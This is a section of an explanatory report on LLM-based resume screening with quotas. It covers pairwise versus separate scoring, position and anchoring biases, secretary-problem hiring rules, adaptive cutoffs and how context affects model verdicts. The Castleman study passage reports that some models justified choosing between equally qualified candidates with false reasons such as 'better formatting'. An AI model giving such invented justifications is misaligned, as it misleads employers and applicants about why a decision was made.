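Cases near the cutoff are close in quality, which makes comparing them harder too. In the best-of-N study, GPT-5 compared pairs of answers that had tied when scored separately. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart. Elo ratings of the 232 papers ordered 64.5% of all pairs correctly, and more than 75% of pairs at least four points apart.

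In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of resumes in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. The models could decline to choose. With one extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the resumes, and GPT-4o-mini did so 50% or 59% of the time. With three extra qualifications, the rates were 99% for Claude and 86% or 97% for GPT-4o-mini. On versions of real resumes from an online forum, the nine models' success rates were 9 percentage points lower on average.

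When the models failed, they rarely picked the worse candidate; for the median model, 93% of failures were refusals to choose. So comparisons can also produce ties, and ties are most likely between similar candidates, where the employer most needs an answer. GPT-5 declared few ties between chatbot answers, but that result doesn't carry over to every judge or kind of case.

Comparison can also do worse than separate scoring on the same task where it had done well. In a stricter test from the best-of-N study, the judge compared all six possible pairs among four answers instead of scoring each answer once. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5's on 40 prompts was 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores did so much better here than in the main test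 that the two tests aren't comparable. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that comparing every pair is the more careful option.

Extra calls are more useful on close decisions. On 500 prompts in the same study, the judge picked the best answer 48.4% of the time when it scored each answer once and 51.4% when it scored each answer five times. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. An employer could likewise score every resume once and use the remaining calls to rescore or compare those near the cutoff.

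### The order in which the cases appear

Comparison introduces an error that separate scoring can't have, because a case's position in the prompt can affect the result. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of resumes in both orders, and all four picked the stronger resume more often when it came second. They reported a difference of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models chose the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first.

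Order also affected choices from lists. The models chose one of four resumes, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders. The strongest resume was most likely to be chosen when it came last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top.

Other models have the opposite bias. In Huang and Zhou's groups of five, GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores to papers near the beginning, even in random groups. An employer therefore can't correct for position with one rule for all models, and a new model version could reverse the effect.

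The harm from position bias depends on how the software orders each pair. If the order is random, the bias adds noise to the ranking. If the software always puts the earlier applicant first, a model that favors the second resume will systematically favor later applicants.

### Contradictory preferences and irrelevant details

Castleman and colleagues argue that a judge that is reliable on pairs can rank a whole pool, since one that always picked the better resume would never form the preference loops described earlier. But real judges do contradict themselves. In Wang and colleagues' *TrustJudge* experiments, Llama-3.1-70B was given small sets of answers to the same question to judge, and it contradicted itself at least once in 15.2% of the sets.

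Most of the contradictions involved ties, for example when A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. That isn't necessarily a mistake. If a tie means that two answers are too close to separate, two small differences can add up to one that the judge notices. A loop of clear wins, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is more serious because no ranking can fit it.

Irrelevant details can also decide a comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi et al., 2025), which Huang and Zhou cite for the biases that comparison introduces, examines this problem. When two candidates are equally good and the judge has to name a winner, it must choose on some basis other than merit, whereas a judge that scores them separately can give both an 8.

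Castleman and colleagues gave models equally qualified candidates to choose from, whose resumes differed in wording and in signs of race and gender. The right answer was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 72% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Some models acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified but then justified a choice with a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

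Irrelevant details can affect separate scores too. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of candidates' surnames on scores, but GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT resume a 55 under one surname and a 78 under another. A cutoff of 70 would have excluded the resume under the first surname but not the second.

### Judging every pair in both orders

The usual remedy for order effects is to show each pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time, and count a win only if the same case wins both times. This doubles the number of comparisons.

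Suppose a judge picks the stronger resume 95% of the time when it comes second and 45% of the time when it comes first. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the stronger resume wins both times in 40% to 45% of pairs, and the weaker one in at most 5%. At least 90% of these consistent verdicts are right, which is much better than using either order alone. But the other 50% to 60% of pairs end in a tie, so judging both orders brings back the ties that comparison was supposed to prevent.

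If the software counts each tie as half a win, the stronger resume's average score is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its chances of winning when it comes first and second. In the example this is 70%, exactly what a single comparison in random order would give on average. The second call removes the luck of the position without making the judge any better at telling the resumes apart.

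The software can remove most of that luck at no extra cost. If each resume meets twenty rivals, it can come first against ten of them and second against the other ten. The advantage of the better position then roughly cancels out, and every call still brings in a new rival. A Bradley–Terry model can also include the advantage as a constant, *h*:

P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + *h*)))

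A negative *h* means that the second position is better. Sports statisticians use the same term for home advantage.

With anchors, an even simpler arrangement is to always put the new resume second. If the model favors the second position, every applicant's win rate will rise, and a cutoff measured on a reference sample in the same order will rise to match. This works unless the bias is so strong that nearly every resume beats nearly every anchor.

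Judging each pair in both orders is more useful when the software can read the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues' baseline judged every pair in both orders and recorded disagreements as ties, and it produced contradictions in 15.2% of sets. Adding the probabilities from the two orders and taking the most likely verdict reduced that share to 4.4%. But a company with access to those probabilities can also use them to weight separate scores. Licht and colleagues used the probabilities for both methods, averaging them across both orders for the pairs, and separate scoring still matched or beat comparison with one call per text.

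## What to do when the pool arrives over time or changes

Even an employer that ranks applicants well can't use the ranking to fill a quota until it has a pool to rank, and most applicants may not have applied when the first decisions are due. The best approach depends on whether decisions can wait and whether later applicants will resemble earlier ones.

If decisions can wait until applications close, the software can rank the whole pool and take the top 10%. The employer can also delay only the decisions near the cutoff. With a reference sample of 400 resumes, the true cutoff could plausibly lie anywhere between the 28th and 52nd highest scores. The employer can immediately accept new applicants who score above that range and reject those who score below it, so only about 6% have to wait for the final ranking.

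If an agent must decide each case immediately but the pool is stable, it can accept about the right share by using a cutoff from a reference sample. If the pool shifts, the same cutoff can lead it to accept far too many or too few cases, as in the earlier example of a stronger pool.

### A 10% rate and a cap of 20

Suppose 200 people apply, and a perfectly measured cutoff gives each of them an independent 10% chance of passing. On average 20 pass, with a standard deviation of

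√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

If a fixed cutoff passes 10% of applicants on average, more than 20 out of 200 will pass about 44% of the time. That suits an employer who wants a long-run rate of 10%, but an employer with exactly 20 places would often accept too many. With a stricter cutoff that passes 7% on average, more than 20 would pass only about 4% of the time, but six places would stay empty on average.

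The employer could instead keep the 10% cutoff and stop after the 20th acceptance. Anyone who applies after that has no chance, however good they are. A larger pool doesn't remove the problem. With 20,000 applicants, the standard deviation of the number accepted is still 42 people, though that is only about 2% of the expected 2,000.

A better way to respect a cap is to adjust the cutoff as places fill. Before each decision, the software divides the number of places left by the number of applicants still to come, then uses a reference sample to convert that share into a cutoff score. Suppose there are 20 places and 100 applicants still to come. If 14 places are taken, the next applicant must score in the top 6%, or in the top 15% if only five are taken. The share falls to zero when no places remain and rises to 100% when there are as many places as applicants left, so exactly 20 people get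 in.

*Uniformly bounded regret in the multi-secretary problem* analyzes a more refined policy based on the same ratio. The paper assumes that scores come from a known distribution with a finite number of possible values, as on a 10-point scale. It proves that the policy's expected loss, compared with seeing every applicant at the start, stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of applicants or places. But computing the ratio requires knowing how many applicants are still to come, which an employer may have to guess.

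### Choosing without a reference sample

An employer hiring for a new kind of job may know nothing about the pool. The secretary problem, a mathematical puzzle from the 1960s, is an extreme version of this. An employer with one vacancy interviews *n* applicants in random order and has to hire or reject each one before seeing the next. The employer can compare an applicant only with earlier ones and wants to hire the single best of the *n*.

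*Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) describes the optimal strategy. The employer rejects the first *n*/*e* applicants, about 37%, and then hires the next one who is better than all of them. If nobody is, the employer hires the last applicant. For large *n*, this strategy hires the best applicant with probability 1/*e*, also about 37%, and no strategy can guarantee more.

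The strategy fails to hire the best applicant 63% of the time. In 37% of cases, the best applicant is among the first 37%, so nobody later can beat them and the employer ends up with whoever comes last. In the other 26%, the employer hires someone who beat the early applicants but isn't the best.

In *Some Variations of the Secretary Problem*, Agrawal and Saxena (2026) found that the chance of success rises significantly if any of the top three applicants will do, and that the employer should then start hiring earlier. They also considered applicants who may appear twice. If a second appearance is certain, the employer should never accept anyone the first time, which shows the value of being able to wait.

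Robert Kleinberg extended the problem in 2005 to choosing *k* applicants with the highest possible total value. For 20 places and 200 applicants, his algorithm fills up to ten places from the first 100 applicants by applying the same procedure to them. It then uses those 100 as a reference sample, accepting later applicants who beat the sample's tenth highest score until all 20 places are full.

According to *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, Kleinberg's algorithm achieves on average at least this share of the total value of the best *k* applicants:

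1 − 5/√*k*

The guarantee is 50% for 100 places, 75% for 400 and 95% for 10,000. For 20 places the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may do much better on an ordinary pool.

The guarantees depend on applicants arriving in random order. If the strongest people apply early, the cutoff based on the first half will be too high, and the employer may leave places empty. If they apply late, the places may run out before they arrive. The basic model also assumes that the employer judges every applicant correctly, which a language model doesn't do.

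### Hiring above the average of those already hired

Some employers have no fixed number of places and want the quality of their staff to keep rising. Norvig (2006), in *Hiring*, described Google's approach of hiring only candidates above the mean of its current employees. He called it the Lake Wobegon strategy, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

Broder, Kirsch and colleagues (2008), in *The Hiring Problem and Lake Wobegon Strategies*, compared hiring above the mean with hiring above the median. They measured quality as a percentile of the applicant pool and assumed that the pool was stable and that interviews revealed quality exactly. Starting from one employee at the 50th percentile, the two rules should give these results:

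| People hired | Interviews, above the mean | Share of applicants who then pass | Interviews, above the median | Share of applicants who then pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5,261 | 3.5% | 33,024 | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 41,986 | 1.8% | 525,312 | 0.2% |
| 4,096 | 335,682 | 0.9% | 8,392,704 | 0.05% |

Under both rules, average quality keeps rising toward the top of the scale. The remaining gap is within a constant factor of the gap the employer could have achieved by interviewing the same people and then choosing the best. But neither rule can maintain a 10% quota, because every good hire raises the standard for the next applicant. The median rule is much stricter, since two new hires above the median always raise it to the next employee in the ranking.

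The first hires also have a lasting influence. If the first employee is at the 90th percentile instead of the 50th, the expected gap after any number of hires is a fifth as large, and the expected number of interviews is five times as large.

An agent could follow a Lake Wobegon rule by accident. If it stores the resumes it has accepted and passes a new one only when it is better than the typical stored one, it will accept a smaller and smaller share of applicants even though the pool hasn't changed. To keep accepting 10%, it has to compare each new resume with those of all earlier applicants, including the ones it rejected.

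### A cutoff that follows the acceptance rate

When the pool shifts, software can adjust the cutoff after every decision without storing any resumes:

new cutoff = old cutoff + step × (*a* − *q*)

Here *a* is 1 if the applicant passed and 0 if not, and *q* is the target share. With a 10% target and a step of one point, each acceptance raises the cutoff by 0.9 points and each rejection lowers it by 0.1:

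| Applicant | Score | Cutoff | Decision | New cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 80.0 | Reject | 79.9 |
| 2 | 85 | 79.9 | Accept | 80.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 80.8 | Reject | 80.7 |
| 4 | 64 | 80.7 | Reject | 80.6 |
| 5 | 91 | 80.6 | Accept | 81.5 |

The cutoff stops drifting when one applicant in ten passes, because nine rejections then cancel one acceptance. Adding up all the changes gives an exact relationship for *n* applicants:

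acceptances − *q* · *n* = (final cutoff − first cutoff) / step

If the cutoff moves in steps of one point and rises from 80 to 85 over 1,000 applicants, the software has accepted exactly 105 people, five more than its target of 100. This relationship holds for any order of arrival and any change in the pool. If scores run from 0 to 100, the cutoff can't move much beyond that range, so the number accepted is never off target by more than about 100. For 10,000 applicants, that is an error of at most about one percentage point in the acceptance rate. The rule therefore guarantees a long-run rate, but it can't enforce a hard cap.

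A larger step lets the cutoff adapt faster but makes it fluctuate more. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, a step of one point makes the cutoff fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. After a small shift in the pool, the cutoff moves about two thirds of the way to its new level within 60 applicants. A step of 0.1 points reduces the fluctuation to about 0.5 points, but the adjustment takes ten times as long.

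The third applicant in the table was unlucky, since a score of 80 would have passed just before the second applicant was accepted. When the pool really improves, many more people are rejected with scores that would have passed earlier. If scores average 70, the cutoff settles near 83. If later applicants are half a standard deviation better, it climbs to about 88, and someone with an 85 who would have gotten an interview in March is rejected in June.

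That may be acceptable when interviews are scarce, but the rule works the same way whatever the reason more people are passing. If they are passing because a new model version scores more generously, raising the cutoff is the right correction. The employer can check for this by rescoring stored resumes, as it would after any change of model.

The same flaw lowers the standard for a moderator with a quota of flags. When users stop posting abuse, the moderator has to flag milder posts to meet the quota.

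### How people's standards shift

People can do something similar without any quota. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed participants 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, blue dots became rare after the first 200 dots. They began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while participants who saw a steady mix didn't change.

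Participants shifted their standard even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to be consistent, or paid for being consistent. When blue dots became more common, they shifted it the other way. The researchers found the same pattern with 800 computer-generated faces, some of them threatening, and with 240 research proposals, some of them unethical. As unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

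Levari and colleagues note that some concepts should adapt to what is available. When yellow bananas are scarce, a shopper should count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer shouldn't count jaywalking as assault just because violent crime has fallen. The shopper's judgment is like a quota, while the officer is supposed to apply a fixed standard.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people, both with and without telling them after each answer whether they were right. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier study, and fewer with feedback. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed, so the shift came from where they set the cutoff for blue.

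The researchers suggest that people watch different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they may notice that they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes". With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less.

Feedback seems to have the more robust effect of the two. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to spot abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells became rare, both groups grew stricter if they received feedback, though the professionals somewhat less so. Neither group changed much without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar pattern in a large online study of skin lesions. It also found that people who had received feedback while targets were rare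 stayed stricter in the next set of images.

People also react to their own recent decisions, as the business school interviewers seemed to do with each day's scores. Chen and colleagues found that judges, loan officers and umpires tended to alternate their decisions. The tendency was stronger in less experienced and more moderate decision-makers, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when there was less incentive to be accurate. The researchers couldn't fully rule out that each case looked different beside the one before it. A screener with this habit might stay closer to a 10% rate than one who made independent decisions, but might also reject a good applicant who happened to follow two other good ones.

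### Agents that can see their earlier decisions

Judging each case in a fresh call prevents such reactions in an agent, but companies often run many cases through one conversation to save tokens, which keeps the earlier verdicts in the model's context.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on code reviews, user comments and meals. Each model judged the same items alone and after a history of 5 to 50 earlier questions, with answers that were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. On average, these histories changed the probability of a verdict by about five percentage points. Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50, and verdicts shifted about twice as much on items the model was already uncertain about as on the others.

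The direction of the shift is less clear than its size. Temkit reports that models moved toward the more common answer in the history, which is the opposite of avoiding streaks. But the average bias score is negative, which the paper defines as a shift away from that answer. Elsewhere the paper calls a model with a positive score contrarian, so the definition may have the wrong sign. The size is also somewhat uncertain, because about 7% of responses gave no readable verdict, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favorable assumption about them.

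Earlier scores can also influence a model when it judges the same case again. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a randomly chosen previous score below 4. Seven models gave lower scores on average than they did without this information. The share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 points for GPT-4.1, but didn't change detectably for two Llama models. In a follow-up test on one model and one task, a warning to disregard the information didn't reduce the effect. An employer who lets people reapply should keep their old scores out of the prompt.

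Other evidence suggests that most individual verdicts are stable. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most judges kept the same verdict on a large majority of items when given new context. The items on which they changed their verdict tended to be about things that appear less often in a large training dataset. This is compatible with Temkit's results, since a small average shift can come from a minority of uncertain cases. Those cases are also the most likely to be near a cutoff.

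*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) came closer to the human experiments by varying how much harmful text a long input contained. Models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when such sentences were rare, which looks more like the strictness of people who get feedback than like the expanding concepts that Levari and colleagues found. When models judged sentences one at a time, they flagged more than were harmful. The harmful sentences didn't become rarer partway through a series of decisions, so the test doesn't show whether a model's standard would drift as a pool changed.

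Temkit recommends a fresh context for every item. If a company has to use the same context for several items, Temkit suggests mixing those likely to get a "yes" with those likely to get a "no", although even balanced histories pushed the models somewhat toward "no".

### Keeping the count in code

An agent can have a running count without seeing its old verdicts. For example, the software could provide the number of places left and the estimated number of applicants, such as six places for 100 applicants. Research on shared budgets gives some idea of how well a model would use this information, although the budgets studied limit tool use or computation, not acceptances.

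Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, gave agents tasks with priced tools and a stated budget. On 115 questions that required an expensive research tool, GPT-5.4 never used the tool when the budget was too small for it, and used it only once and three times with two budgets that were large enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, used the expensive tool when it didn't need to. On 72 questions that cheap searches could answer, its use of the tool rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of questions as its budget grew. Wu and colleagues conclude that a budget has to be part of the rule that selects actions, because stating it in the prompt isn't enough.

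*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to a cap on places, in which models had to divide one budget among six problems. It compared each model's score with the score from the best allocation it could calculate using the model's results on the same problems one at a time. The calculated allocation did better in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject and test conditions. When the budget was tight, the most common reason models missed problems they could have solved was that they had used too much of the budget on others. An agent that gives away its 20 places too early makes a similar mistake.

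Comparing a model with the calculated allocation is unfair, because the calculation uses the model's results on each problem to set how much effort that problem gets. A more realistic test compared three models' own choices with fixed scheduling rules when total effort was tightly limited. At least one rule beat the model in six of nine combinations of model and subject, though no rule was best in every subject. A simple rule can easily go wrong here, because dividing effort among different problems requires judgment. A quota is easier to handle, because the software needs only the number of places left, an estimate of the applicants still to come and a distribution of scores.

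The model should therefore score each resume without seeing the count, and code should turn the count into a cutoff.

Code can also get the count wrong if many calls run at once. Suppose one of 20 places remains and two strong resumes are scored at the same time. If the software checks the count for both before it records either acceptance, it will accept 21 people. Scoring can run in parallel, but the software has to finish each decision and update the count before it makes the next one.
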